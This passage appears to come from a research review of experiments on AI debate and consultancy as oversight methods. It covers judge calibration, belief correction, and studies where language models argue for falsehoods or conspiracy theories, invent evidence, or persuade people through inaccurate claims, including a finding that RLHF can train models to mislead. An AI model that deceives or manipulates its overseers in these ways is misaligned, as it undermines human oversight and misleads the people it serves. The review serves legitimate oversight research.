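The two studies conflict mainly on very confident verdicts. In human debates, Michael and colleagues' judges were also underconfident when they were less than 90% sure. The response scale may explain part of the conflict, because Khan and colleagues' judges could not report more than 95% confidence. A judge who felt certain and was right 95% of the time would look perfectly calibrated on that scale, but overconfident if they could answer 99%.

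Feedback may also have mattered. Michael and colleagues' participants learned the right answer after each debate and met to discuss what had gone wrong. Khan and colleagues gave judges no feedback after their initial training, so judges who were right more often than they thought had no way to find out. The lack of feedback could explain their underconfidence, but the overconfidence in Michael and colleagues' study is then more surprising, since those judges had many chances to learn from confident mistakes.

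The scoring rule probably didn't cause that overconfidence. Under Michael and colleagues' rule, going from 95% to 99% confidence adds 0.06 to the score if the judge is right and subtracts 2.32 if the judge is wrong. This increase in confidence raises the expected score only for judges who are right at least 97.5% of the time. Judges were overconfident despite this penalty, perhaps because a place on a leaderboard was a weak incentive.

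Selection could also have contributed. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of their 30 recruits, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, and such people may be more cautious than average. Neither team varied the scale, feedback, scoring or selection separately, so the cause is still unknown.

It also matters to an overseer whether confident verdicts are more likely to be right. Confidence was a fairly good guide in Khan and colleagues' debates, where 94% of the more confident verdicts were right, compared with 77% of the others. In Michael and colleagues' human debates the difference was small, with accuracy of 88% at the highest confidence and 84% overall. But those judges could continue a debate until they felt sure, so a large share of their final verdicts may have been very confident, which would keep the two figures close.

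### A rival that is wrong half the time

In both studies, debate's ten-point lead is over an adviser that defends the wrong answer half the time. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is a weak baseline, because judges will naturally do better if they always hear both sides than if they hear only the wrong side half the time.

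Sudhir and colleagues also think that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would be more accurate than the average judge in either debate study, but would provide no oversight, because the AI would be rewarded as much for lying as for telling the truth.

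Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much an AI gains by defending the true answer instead of the false one. Let *p*<sub>true</sub> be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the AI argues for that. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

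If judges believe a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. If they believe both equally, the difference is zero, however accurate the AI is.

By a simpler version of this measure, however, consultancy is a better comparison than the criticism suggests. Suppose the AI is rewarded only when the judge picks its answer. As before, let *h* be the share of right answers that judges accept and *f* the share of wrong ones. When the consultant is right half the time,

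$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h + 1 - f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h - f = 2\times\text{accuracy} - 1.$$

In a debate, the same expression equals the right side's win rate minus the wrong side's. In Khan and colleagues' study, defending the truth therefore raised an AI's chance of winning by 76 percentage points in debate and 56 in consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' study, the increase was 68 points for human debaters and about 48 for human consultants. In both studies, debate gave a stronger incentive to be honest, which a training method needs. Sudhir and colleagues' own measure uses the judge's probabilities and could rank the formats differently, since it also depends on how sure judges are when they are wrong.

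The criticism is stronger if the aim is to help an overseer decide about a single answer. The realistic alternative to debate is then open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for and is usually right. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with such an AI, seeing its arguments for both answers did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

A judge can also hear both sides without a debate, through a separate consultancy for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared this method with debate, using an AI judge. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time after one consultancy, 82.2% after two and 82.5% after a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing both sides thus accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single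 consultancy on the easier questions and about 60% of it on the harder ones. The experiments with human judges didn't include this comparison, so we don't know how much the rebuttals helped people.

### Facts as well as arguments

Verified quotes also make the results harder to interpret, because they give the judge facts from the text. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on the quotes. Perhaps judges could do just as well with the quotes alone.

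Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested human judges with quotes alone, but Khan and colleagues did test an AI judge this way. The AI judge was most accurate when it saw only quotes, less accurate with quotes and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. The arguments apparently helped the side with the wrong answer more than the side with the right one. Khan and colleagues kept arguments in their main experiments because they make debates more natural for people to read and closer to real use.

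Parrish and colleagues also found that judges benefited from excerpts but not from arguments. Their null result does not really conflict with the later successes, because they tested whether arguments help people who already have the excerpts, whereas the later studies tested whether two opposing advisers are better than one.

Michael and colleagues attribute the difference to three changes in their design: judges could ask questions, debates had no fixed length, and judges could not skim the story. But Khan and colleagues' debates had a fixed length, and judges did just as well when they only read them as when they could ask questions. Hiding the story, together with the different comparison, is therefore a more likely explanation.

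Debate may still help by improving the choice of quotes, because each debater has a reason to quote what the other leaves out. Judges were more accurate after human debates than after human consultancies, even though they saw less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%), so the amount of text cannot explain debate's advantage. Better quotes would help an overseer even if the arguments around them added nothing.

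This benefit depends on having a source that both sides accept and software can check. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right. Scientific questions are harder, because a debater can quote a study accurately even if the study itself is wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* mentions the related concern that hidden texts and verified quotes limit how fully these experiments can test the advantages theory predicts for debate.

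Judges also had no reason to favour either answer at the start of the debates about stories. Rahman and colleagues used no hidden text and had people judge debates about factual claims that many already had an opinion on.

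## Debates on facts about which judges already hold opinions

People who judge a claim about COVID-19 or nuclear fusion already have beliefs about the subject, some of them wrong. Belief bias, which worried Irving and colleagues, could then lead these judges to dismiss a sound argument. Two studies asked judges for a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the exchange, to separate what they learned from what they already thought.

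### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 of them as judges. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether factual claims were true. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps people hospitalised with COVID-19, and another was that infected people without symptoms may carry as much of the virus as people who feel ill.

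GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. The researchers gave it reliable web pages to cite for the true side and pages containing misinformation to cite for the false side. Judges could not read these pages, only what the AI wrote about them. Each format had 448 sessions, which took about 11 minutes each.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
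| Accuracy | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Brier score | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Minimum gap between confidence and accuracy (calculated) | 20 points | 15 points | 17 points | 31 points |

Debate made judges about seven points more accurate, while consultancy barely changed their accuracy. All 68 judges took part in consultancies first, but the researchers picked only 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges were hardly more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before the consultancies, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19. However, they may well have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already practised on several claims. Both advantages would inflate debate's ten-point lead over consultancy.

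Each judge also took part in about seven consultancies and nine debates on average. Verdicts by the same person tend to resemble one another, so the 448 sessions provide less information than verdicts from 448 different people would. Even if they were worth only half as many independent verdicts, a ten-point lead would be unlikely to arise by chance. The choice of judges and the order of the formats are bigger concerns, because more sessions would not fix them.

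The paper's abstract reports a lead of 4 to 10 points for debate across claims about COVID-19 and climate change. But according to an appendix, the climate experiments used only AI judges, so the COVID-19 results are stronger evidence about human judges.

### More sure and no more accurate

Judges' Brier scores were slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50% before either exchange, slightly better after debate, and much worse after consultancy. A simple calculation shows how far confidence must have strayed from accuracy. Let *B* be the Brier score and *r* the share of verdicts that were right. Rearranging Murphy's decomposition gives

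$$\text{miscalibration} = B - r(1-r) + \text{resolution} \;\ge\; B - r(1-r),$$

because resolution cannot be negative. After consultancy, the right-hand side is 0.335 − 0.24, or 0.095. Miscalibration is an average of squared gaps, so its square root gives a typical gap, which here is at least 31 percentage points. It had been at least 17 points before consultancy. For debate, the minimum fell from 20 points to 15.

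Some judges may have used a rating of 0 to mean "no idea", which would inflate all of these gaps. The direction of change is more reliable than its size, since the same people used the same scale before and after each exchange. In their own analysis, Rahman and colleagues found that judges were significantly overconfident at the upper end of the scale after consultancy. They also report that debate reduced harmful reversals, in which a judge switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

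### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate. Based on the reported odds ratios, the two groups were about equally accurate after debate, at roughly 71% and 69%, but after consultancy mainstream judges were right only about 56% of the time, compared with 64% for sceptics. This suggests that debate's lead was larger for mainstream judges mainly because they did so badly with a single adviser, rather than because debate mostly helps people who already trust the scientific consensus.

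The difference between mainstream and sceptical judges was not statistically significant in either format, and neither was the difference in how much debate helped each group. The 95% interval for the latter runs from debate helping sceptics slightly more to debate helping mainstream judges much more. If these differences are real, they may arise because people with mainstream views are readier to believe an adviser who cites sources, even when the adviser is wrong. Sceptics may have distrusted the consultant more, which would have protected them in the half of sessions where it was misleading.

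The labels are also a weaker guide to the judges' starting opinions than they seem. Someone who believes that COVID-19 came from a laboratory may have no view on whether men produce more antibodies than women, which was one of the claims debated. It is encouraging that sceptics did about as well as everyone else after debate. But many of the claims did not concern the beliefs that made them sceptics, so the result does not show that debate can overturn a belief that matters to someone.

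### Science that few people follow

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tied their questions more closely to what judges believed. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including mirror life, lab-grown embryo models and very fast "exascale" computers. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief, then ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. According to the true statement in one pair, a machine called Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022. According to the false one, it was the first public petascale computer, a slower class, and made it possible for scientists to start thinking about exascale machines. Anyone who believes that exascale computers do not yet exist will naturally choose the false statement.

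Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words each per round. Their advantage over the judge was that they knew more about the subject, and they had no hidden text to quote from. Each of the 507 participants judged only one exchange, so no judge could improve with practice or count more than once in the results.

| What participants did | Judges (inferred) | Right before | Right after the exchange | Right after discussion |
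|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |

The paper's main result is the 16-point gain in the second row. It remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Consultancy did not improve accuracy but made people more confident, as it had on COVID-19. This time each format had different judges, so the selection and practice that complicate Rahman and colleagues' comparison cannot explain the pattern.

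However, a significant gain in one group and no gain in another do not show that the groups differ. After the exchanges, judges of debates were about nine points more accurate than judges of consultancies, but with only 92 and 80 people in the two groups, chance could easily produce a gap that large.

### Why the starting point matters

The 92 judges in the main debate group happened to start about ten points below the others. People who don't know the answer to a two-way question are partly guessing, so a group that starts with unusually many wrong guesses will tend to move back towards the average when asked again, whatever it has read in between. This probably accounts for some of the 16 points.

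Participants in the conditions with discussion also answered, read a debate on the same pair of statements and answered again before they discussed anything, so we can pool them with the main group. Together, the 324 judges went from 48% to 59%, a gain of about ten points. This seems a better estimate than 16 points, and it is closer to the seven points on COVID-19.

The researchers also kept the numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. This lets them see whether debate corrects mistaken people and whether it misleads people who were right, but it can also lower the judges' average accuracy before debate. Suppose people with the true belief get 70% of the specific questions right and people with the false belief get 25%. If four in five people hold the true belief, average accuracy before any debate is 61% in an ordinary sample and 47.5% in a balanced one.

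A lower start leaves more mistakes to correct and fewer right answers to lose. If *s* is the share of judges who start out right, *k* the share of wrong answers that debate corrects, and *m* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

$$\text{gain} = (1-s)\,k - s\,m.$$

Suppose debate corrects 40% of mistaken judges (*k*) and misleads 18% of those who were right (*m*). These rates are invented, but they reproduce the reported 16-point gain from a start of 41.3%. At the same rates, a group that started at 63%, as the COVID-19 judges did, would gain only about three points. A group that started above 69% would become less accurate, even though debate would still correct mistaken judges at more than twice the rate at which it misled the others.

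Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed, but some of that difference reflects how many judges were wrong to begin with. The size of a gain in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful debate would be to a different set of overseers. The rates at which debate corrects wrong beliefs and reverses right ones would be more informative.

### How far to trust a confident verdict

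Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy after these debates. Judges gave 27.6% of their verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of these were right, compared with 61% of all verdicts. These figures combine the main debate group with the people who later discussed their verdicts with one another. The percentages are consistent with 60 confident verdicts out of 217, in which case about 56% of the others were right. An overseer could therefore act on confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, but this would settle only about a quarter of the questions.

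Yet calibrated judges would have been right on at least 85% of these verdicts, ten points more than the actual judges were. The overconfidence is even worse if judges took 0 on the scale to mean a pure guess, which is a natural reading of its label, "not at all confident". With about 60 such verdicts, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%, but that whole range is below 85%.

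Raising the confidence threshold from 75 to 85 increased the accuracy of the verdicts only from 74% to 75%. Khan and colleagues' judges were right far more often when they were confident, but their debaters had verified quotes. A judge who reads confident claims about embryo research has nothing comparable to check.

People who were unsure before the debate seemed to benefit around four points more than the others, but this difference was not significant no matter how the researchers divided the sample.

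### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a jury does better than a single judge, by combining verdicts they had already collected. With majority voting, juries were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure in any of the human conditions.

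These gains of more than 19 points are larger than any that individuals achieved, and majority voting can account for most of the difference. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, or about three judges each. In the same data, about 47.5% of individuals were right before the debate and 61% after it. If three such people vote and their errors are unrelated, the majority should be right 46% of the time before the debate and 66% after it. The gain widens because, as Condorcet's theorem implies, voting lowers accuracy when individuals are right less than half the time and raises it when they are right more than half the time.

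The more useful comparison for an overseer is between a group and one person after the debate, where majority voting added about two points and weighted voting about five. Weighted voting beat majority voting by just two groups in 72, so there is little reason yet to prefer it. It could also backfire on questions where the most confident people are wrong, as Koriat found with general knowledge.

These votes do not provide independent support for debate either. They reuse answers already counted in the individual results, and when a group of judges improves, its votes will nearly always show improvement too. The researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses, but that correction does not account for the reused answers.

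Discussion did not detectably improve accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, one person discussed the question with two AI models, each assigned to one of the statements, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant. The second format is effectively a further debate in which the judge takes part.

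The groups studied by Trouche and colleagues gained far more from discussion, but they were discussing a logic puzzle, and a member who solved it could prove the answer to the others. Nobody in a group of laypeople can prove that Frontier was an exascale computer. They have all just read the same kind of argument about it, so they can offer one another little except their impressions of which debater sounded right.

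### From one question to the next

A debate about one claim would be more useful if it also corrected a broader misconception. In the last condition, participants read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. For example, a participant might read a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and then judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

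Judges were right 58.4% of the time about statements they had not just seen debated. This result is too uncertain to show whether the benefit of debate transfers. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance accuracy, and the result was not significant after correction (*p* = 1.0). Carro and colleagues take it as a sign of transfer because accuracy was nearly the same as for the statements judges had just seen debated. But the interval for the difference between the two debate conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is consistent with either full transfer or none.

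The *p*-value of 1.0 reflects a strict correction applied to a modest result from about 89 people, so it is not evidence that transfer failed. The design makes transfer fairly easy, because the researchers instructed the debaters to argue from the general belief throughout. Once a reader accepts that supersonic airliners existed, the answer about the accident almost follows. This condition could not test whether people would carry over something subtler, such as a better sense of which arguments to distrust.

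### AI models as judges of the same debates

Both papers also tested AI models as judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, the models first judged the debates using whatever they already knew. Then the researchers instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief, in equal numbers.

| Judge | Own knowledge: before debate | Own knowledge: after debate | Assigned belief: before debate | Assigned belief: after debate |
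|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90%* | 52% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 53% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | 50% | 60%* |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | 54% | 61%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 52% | 51% |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Among the models using their own knowledge, debate clearly helped only GPT-5.2, and all three small open models tested became less accurate. Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72% to about 48%. Consultancy also reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84% to 77%.

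The larger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could teach them little and gave them a well-argued reason to doubt what they knew. The assigned beliefs are also a poor imitation of human ones. The instructions told a model to answer from a given perspective but to revise it if the debate offered strong enough reasons, and models might balance those two demands differently. When assigned the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 4% of the time before the debate and 20% after it, while GPT-5.2 went from 17% to 6%. This difference may reflect how each model follows instructions more than how it treats evidence.

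Panels of models were mostly no more accurate than single models. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference, and the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 panels fell from 49% to 44% when they had to reach a consensus. Some judges gave way to the majority even when consensus wasn't required. In three-model panels without that requirement, 25% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8% of majority judges. Minority judges who had been right changed their answer somewhat more often than those who had been wrong.

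Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed different models and different assigned characters, raising their scores from 58% to 64%. The researchers varied the models and the characters together, so either could be responsible. The experiment is worth repeating with people, because a group recruited from one website may also be less varied than it appears.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and other details of each human participant and told it to judge as that person would. After debate, these imitation judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew the details and 77.3% when they did not, compared with 70.1% for people. Judging without these details, GPT-4o scored 69.8% and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B scored 70.7%.

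Giving GPT-4o personal details about the participants made it a more accurate judge but did not bring its verdicts closer to theirs. After debates, these imitation judges agreed with the real participants 66.1% of the time, while plain GPT-4o, given no personal details, agreed with them 67.9% of the time. Two judges as accurate as the imitation judges and the participants would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. There is therefore little reason to treat the imitation judges as improved versions of the people they were based on. The paper does not establish why a description of a sceptical layperson should improve a model's knowledge of medicine.

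### Learning from the argument or from the facts in it

Carro and colleagues plausibly suggest that debate helped people more than models because it works best when it supplies information the judge lacks. People knew little about exascale computing, and a debate gave them up to 600 words on it from a well-informed AI. The consultant, writing at the same length per round, could supply only about half as much, all of it for one side.

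The COVID-19 debates also seem to have worked largely by supplying facts. Two AI models classified the debaters' tactics, and both found that debaters offered conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of cases but pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% to 8%. The theory of debate relies on an opponent exposing a lie, which seems to have happened much less often than an opponent offering different facts.

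If people learned mainly from the facts in the debates, they might learn just as much from a short neutral article. Neither study included a group that read one. In Si and colleagues' small fact-checking experiment, people were right on 73% of claims when they read Wikipedia passages, and the reported figures imply about 69% when they read opposing explanations by ChatGPT. This result is far from conclusive, but it suggests that a neutral article would be a harder baseline for debate to beat than a consultant who is wrong half the time.

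A fair test would give one group the debate and another an equally long summary of the evidence by a neutral author. If both groups did equally well, the debate's advantage over consultancy would come from balanced information. If the debate group did better, the exchange between the two sides would have added something that readers could not get from the facts alone. The summary's author would have to be trustworthy, though, and an overseer with access to such an author would have less need for a debate.

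## Experiments on persuasion when the AI argues for something false

Debate relies on true answers being easier to defend than false ones. Persuasion experiments test part of this idea without an opponent. The same AI argues for the truth with some people and for a falsehood with others, and researchers compare how far each group moves toward the AI's position. If the AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth, judges have some protection even against a single adviser; otherwise, all of their protection has to come from an opposing debater.

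### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory with an AI arguing against it, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to discuss the theory with the AI by text, typically for five to ten minutes. Fact-checking software classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false.

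The table shows the average change in belief, and how many of the AI's supporting claims the software rated false when the AI argued for a theory. Every model except the GPT-4o in the third row was allowed to make up evidence.

| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
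| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o moved people about equally far whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, the 95% interval rules out an advantage for the truth of more than one point. The newer models moved people further, but Gemini was more persuasive when arguing against the theories and Claude when arguing for them. When instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

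People also rated the AI higher when it was misleading them, so a developer who chose between the two versions by user preference would have picked the misleading one. In the first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments for a theory as stronger than its arguments against one (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). They also said the misleading AI taught them more new information, and they found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. Costello and colleagues point out that people had chosen theories they found partly believable, so an AI that argued against one was contradicting them.

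True arguments did have an advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The averages were similar because false arguments produced more small shifts. Small shifts still matter for oversight, since someone near the middle of the scale needs to move only a few points to change a true-or-false verdict.

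The case against the theory also had more effect on what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After hearing the case for it from Claude, Grok or Gemini, the share who would post in support rose by less than nine points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that may be false. Overseers who have to sign their verdicts might be more cautious too, but nobody has tested this.

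### Quizzes with an adviser who may be lying

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and believing one is different from giving a verdict on a question. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-option questions and paid them for right answers. Of the 888 quiz takers in the first study, 180 worked alone. The others discussed each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that the advice might not be helpful. A second study used DeepSeek v3 and some different questions.

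An adviser who argues for the right answer half the time is a consultant, so these quizzes also test consultancy. The column for both kinds of advice is the average of the two columns before it.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid person | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 70.2% | 70.2% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy when the adviser argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy when the adviser argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 57.8% |
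| Accuracy over both kinds of advice (calculated) | 68.8% | 70.2% | 70.7% |
| Average confidence alone | 66.5 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| Average confidence with the adviser | 78.9 | 75.3 | 78.7 |

All three advisers made people more confident but, across both kinds of advice, no more accurate. Claude raised confidence by 12 points, while accuracy fell by about one point. Consultancy produced the same pattern with claims about COVID-19 and with little-known technologies. People's more confident answers were still more likely to be right than their less confident ones.

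Truthful arguments had almost no advantage over deceptive ones in how much they changed the odds of a right answer. People working alone chose the right answer on 70% of the questions, or odds of about 2.4 to 1. Claude's truthful arguments roughly doubled those odds, and its deceptive ones roughly halved them. This comparison is fairer than the raw percentages, which show people choosing Claude's answer 89% of the time when it argued truthfully and 46% of the time when it lied. Because people were already right on most questions, lies had much more room to change their accuracy.

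But this result depends on the questions. About a third of them were forecasts, such as whether a share price would rise, and nobody knew the right answers at the time. On the other questions, accuracy was about 80% when people answered alone, 94% with truthful advice and 60% with deceptive advice. Deceptive advice therefore changed accuracy by more percentage points (20 against 14), but truthful advice had a larger effect on the odds of a correct answer. It multiplied them by about four, while deceptive advice divided them by less than three. Liu, Salvi and colleagues note that people who start out mostly right have little room to improve, which makes truthful persuasion look weaker than it is.

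### How much people knew beforehand

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found signs that the truth does better when people start with stronger views. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the person's first answer. In two of the experiments described here, it was right half the time.

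In the first experiment, that last question was one the participant had been very unsure about. GPT-4.5 persuaded participants 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Some of the rise in confidence would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked a question on which each person's confidence was unusually low. But this cannot explain the whole rise, because participants ended up well above the 64% that a similar group of students averaged across all the questions.

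In the fourth experiment, people were about 90% confident in their first answers. GPT-5 persuaded 78% of them when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference just short of statistical significance. In some conversations, other participants played the adviser, and they persuaded their partners 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. Across AI and human advisers combined, accuracy rose from 50% to 61% and confidence fell from 90% to 78%, the reverse of what happened in the first experiment.

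This is probably because confident people usually know something relevant, even if they have drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and can check an argument against what they know. If so, the truth has the least advantage on questions overseers know little about, which are the ones they most need AI's help with.

Conversation may also help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the third experiment, some people talked to the AI and others saw only a message naming an answer. Among those who got no feedback on their answers, conversations about the first four questions persuaded people 81% of the time when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. For the bare messages, the rates were 25% and 32%. So people got some information from the arguments that they could not get from the answer alone, but the conversations also persuaded them of wrong answers much more often. This comparison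 was exploratory, and on the first question alone the difference between true and false arguments was too small to detect.

### People as liars

The human advisers in the fourth experiment had answered all the questions before the researchers assigned them a side. When they argued against their own first answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned side was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the rates were much closer, at 56% and 43%. People are apparently poor at arguing for something they recognise as false.

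This supports Irving and Askell's worry that human liars give themselves away in ways that an AI might not. It is also a reason for caution about debates between people, where judges may favor the right answer partly because the person defending the wrong one is awkward. Practice may make people better liars, though, since the experienced debaters in Michael and colleagues' study fooled judges more often than GPT-4 did.

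### Learning whom to trust

An overseer who deals with the same AI repeatedly could learn how far to trust it. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the AI either right or wrong on all of the first four questions. In the third experiment, the AI then argued against a correct answer that the participant was about 95% sure of.

| Persuaded to give up the right answer, after a conversation | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
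|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| People got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted an AI that had misled them four times in a row at least as much as one that had been right every time. The ten-point difference in the bottom row was not significant. With feedback, they became much more wary of the AI that had been wrong. But feedback also made people more vulnerable to an AI that had been right and then lied. When it lied, two-thirds of them abandoned a correct answer they had been nearly certain of.

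In the quizzes, people became better at resisting lies over time. Their agreement with Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, and did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they agreed with Claude 61% of the time, compared with 73% before. Perhaps people learned more easily from the quizzes because they knew many of the answers and could sometimes catch Claude lying. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants were right only about half the time on their own and could seldom tell when the AI had misled them. The overseers of a very capable AI would be more like those participants, and would need someone else to check the AI's past answers.

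### More persuasive and less accurate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an AI persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked about political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The experiments show how accurate the claims that changed people's minds were, but they cannot show whether people's views became more correct, because political opinions have no right answer.

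The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to focus on facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made the models' claims less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower.

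The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such an AI would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average AI in the experiments made fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. They would also hear about three times as many accurate claims, which makes the whole case harder to dismiss.

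Making false claims does not seem to make an AI more persuasive. After Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. The results for conspiracy theories are similar. Claude made false claims about half as often as Gemini and Grok, yet moved people at least as far towards the theories. An AI may make false claims because it tries to produce as many factual claims as possible and runs out of true ones.

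Training can create the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and had the debating AI use the highest-scoring reply. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) had reported that training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness.

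Telling the AI to be accurate made it less able to persuade people of conspiracy theories, as the table of conspiracy results shows. With this instruction, standard GPT-4o moved people 4.6 points towards a theory, compared with 11.9 without it, and remained about as good at arguing against theories. The shift towards theories was smaller partly because the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed in 15% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points in those. Belief must have risen by about eight points in the remaining conversations, so the AI's arguments for the theories were weaker but still persuasive.

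An AI can still mislead people with true facts by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 11 to 12 points in the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. Checking each claim would therefore only partly protect an overseer. The instruction also depends on the model knowing what is true and obeying, which an overseer may be unable to assume.

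### When an opponent answers

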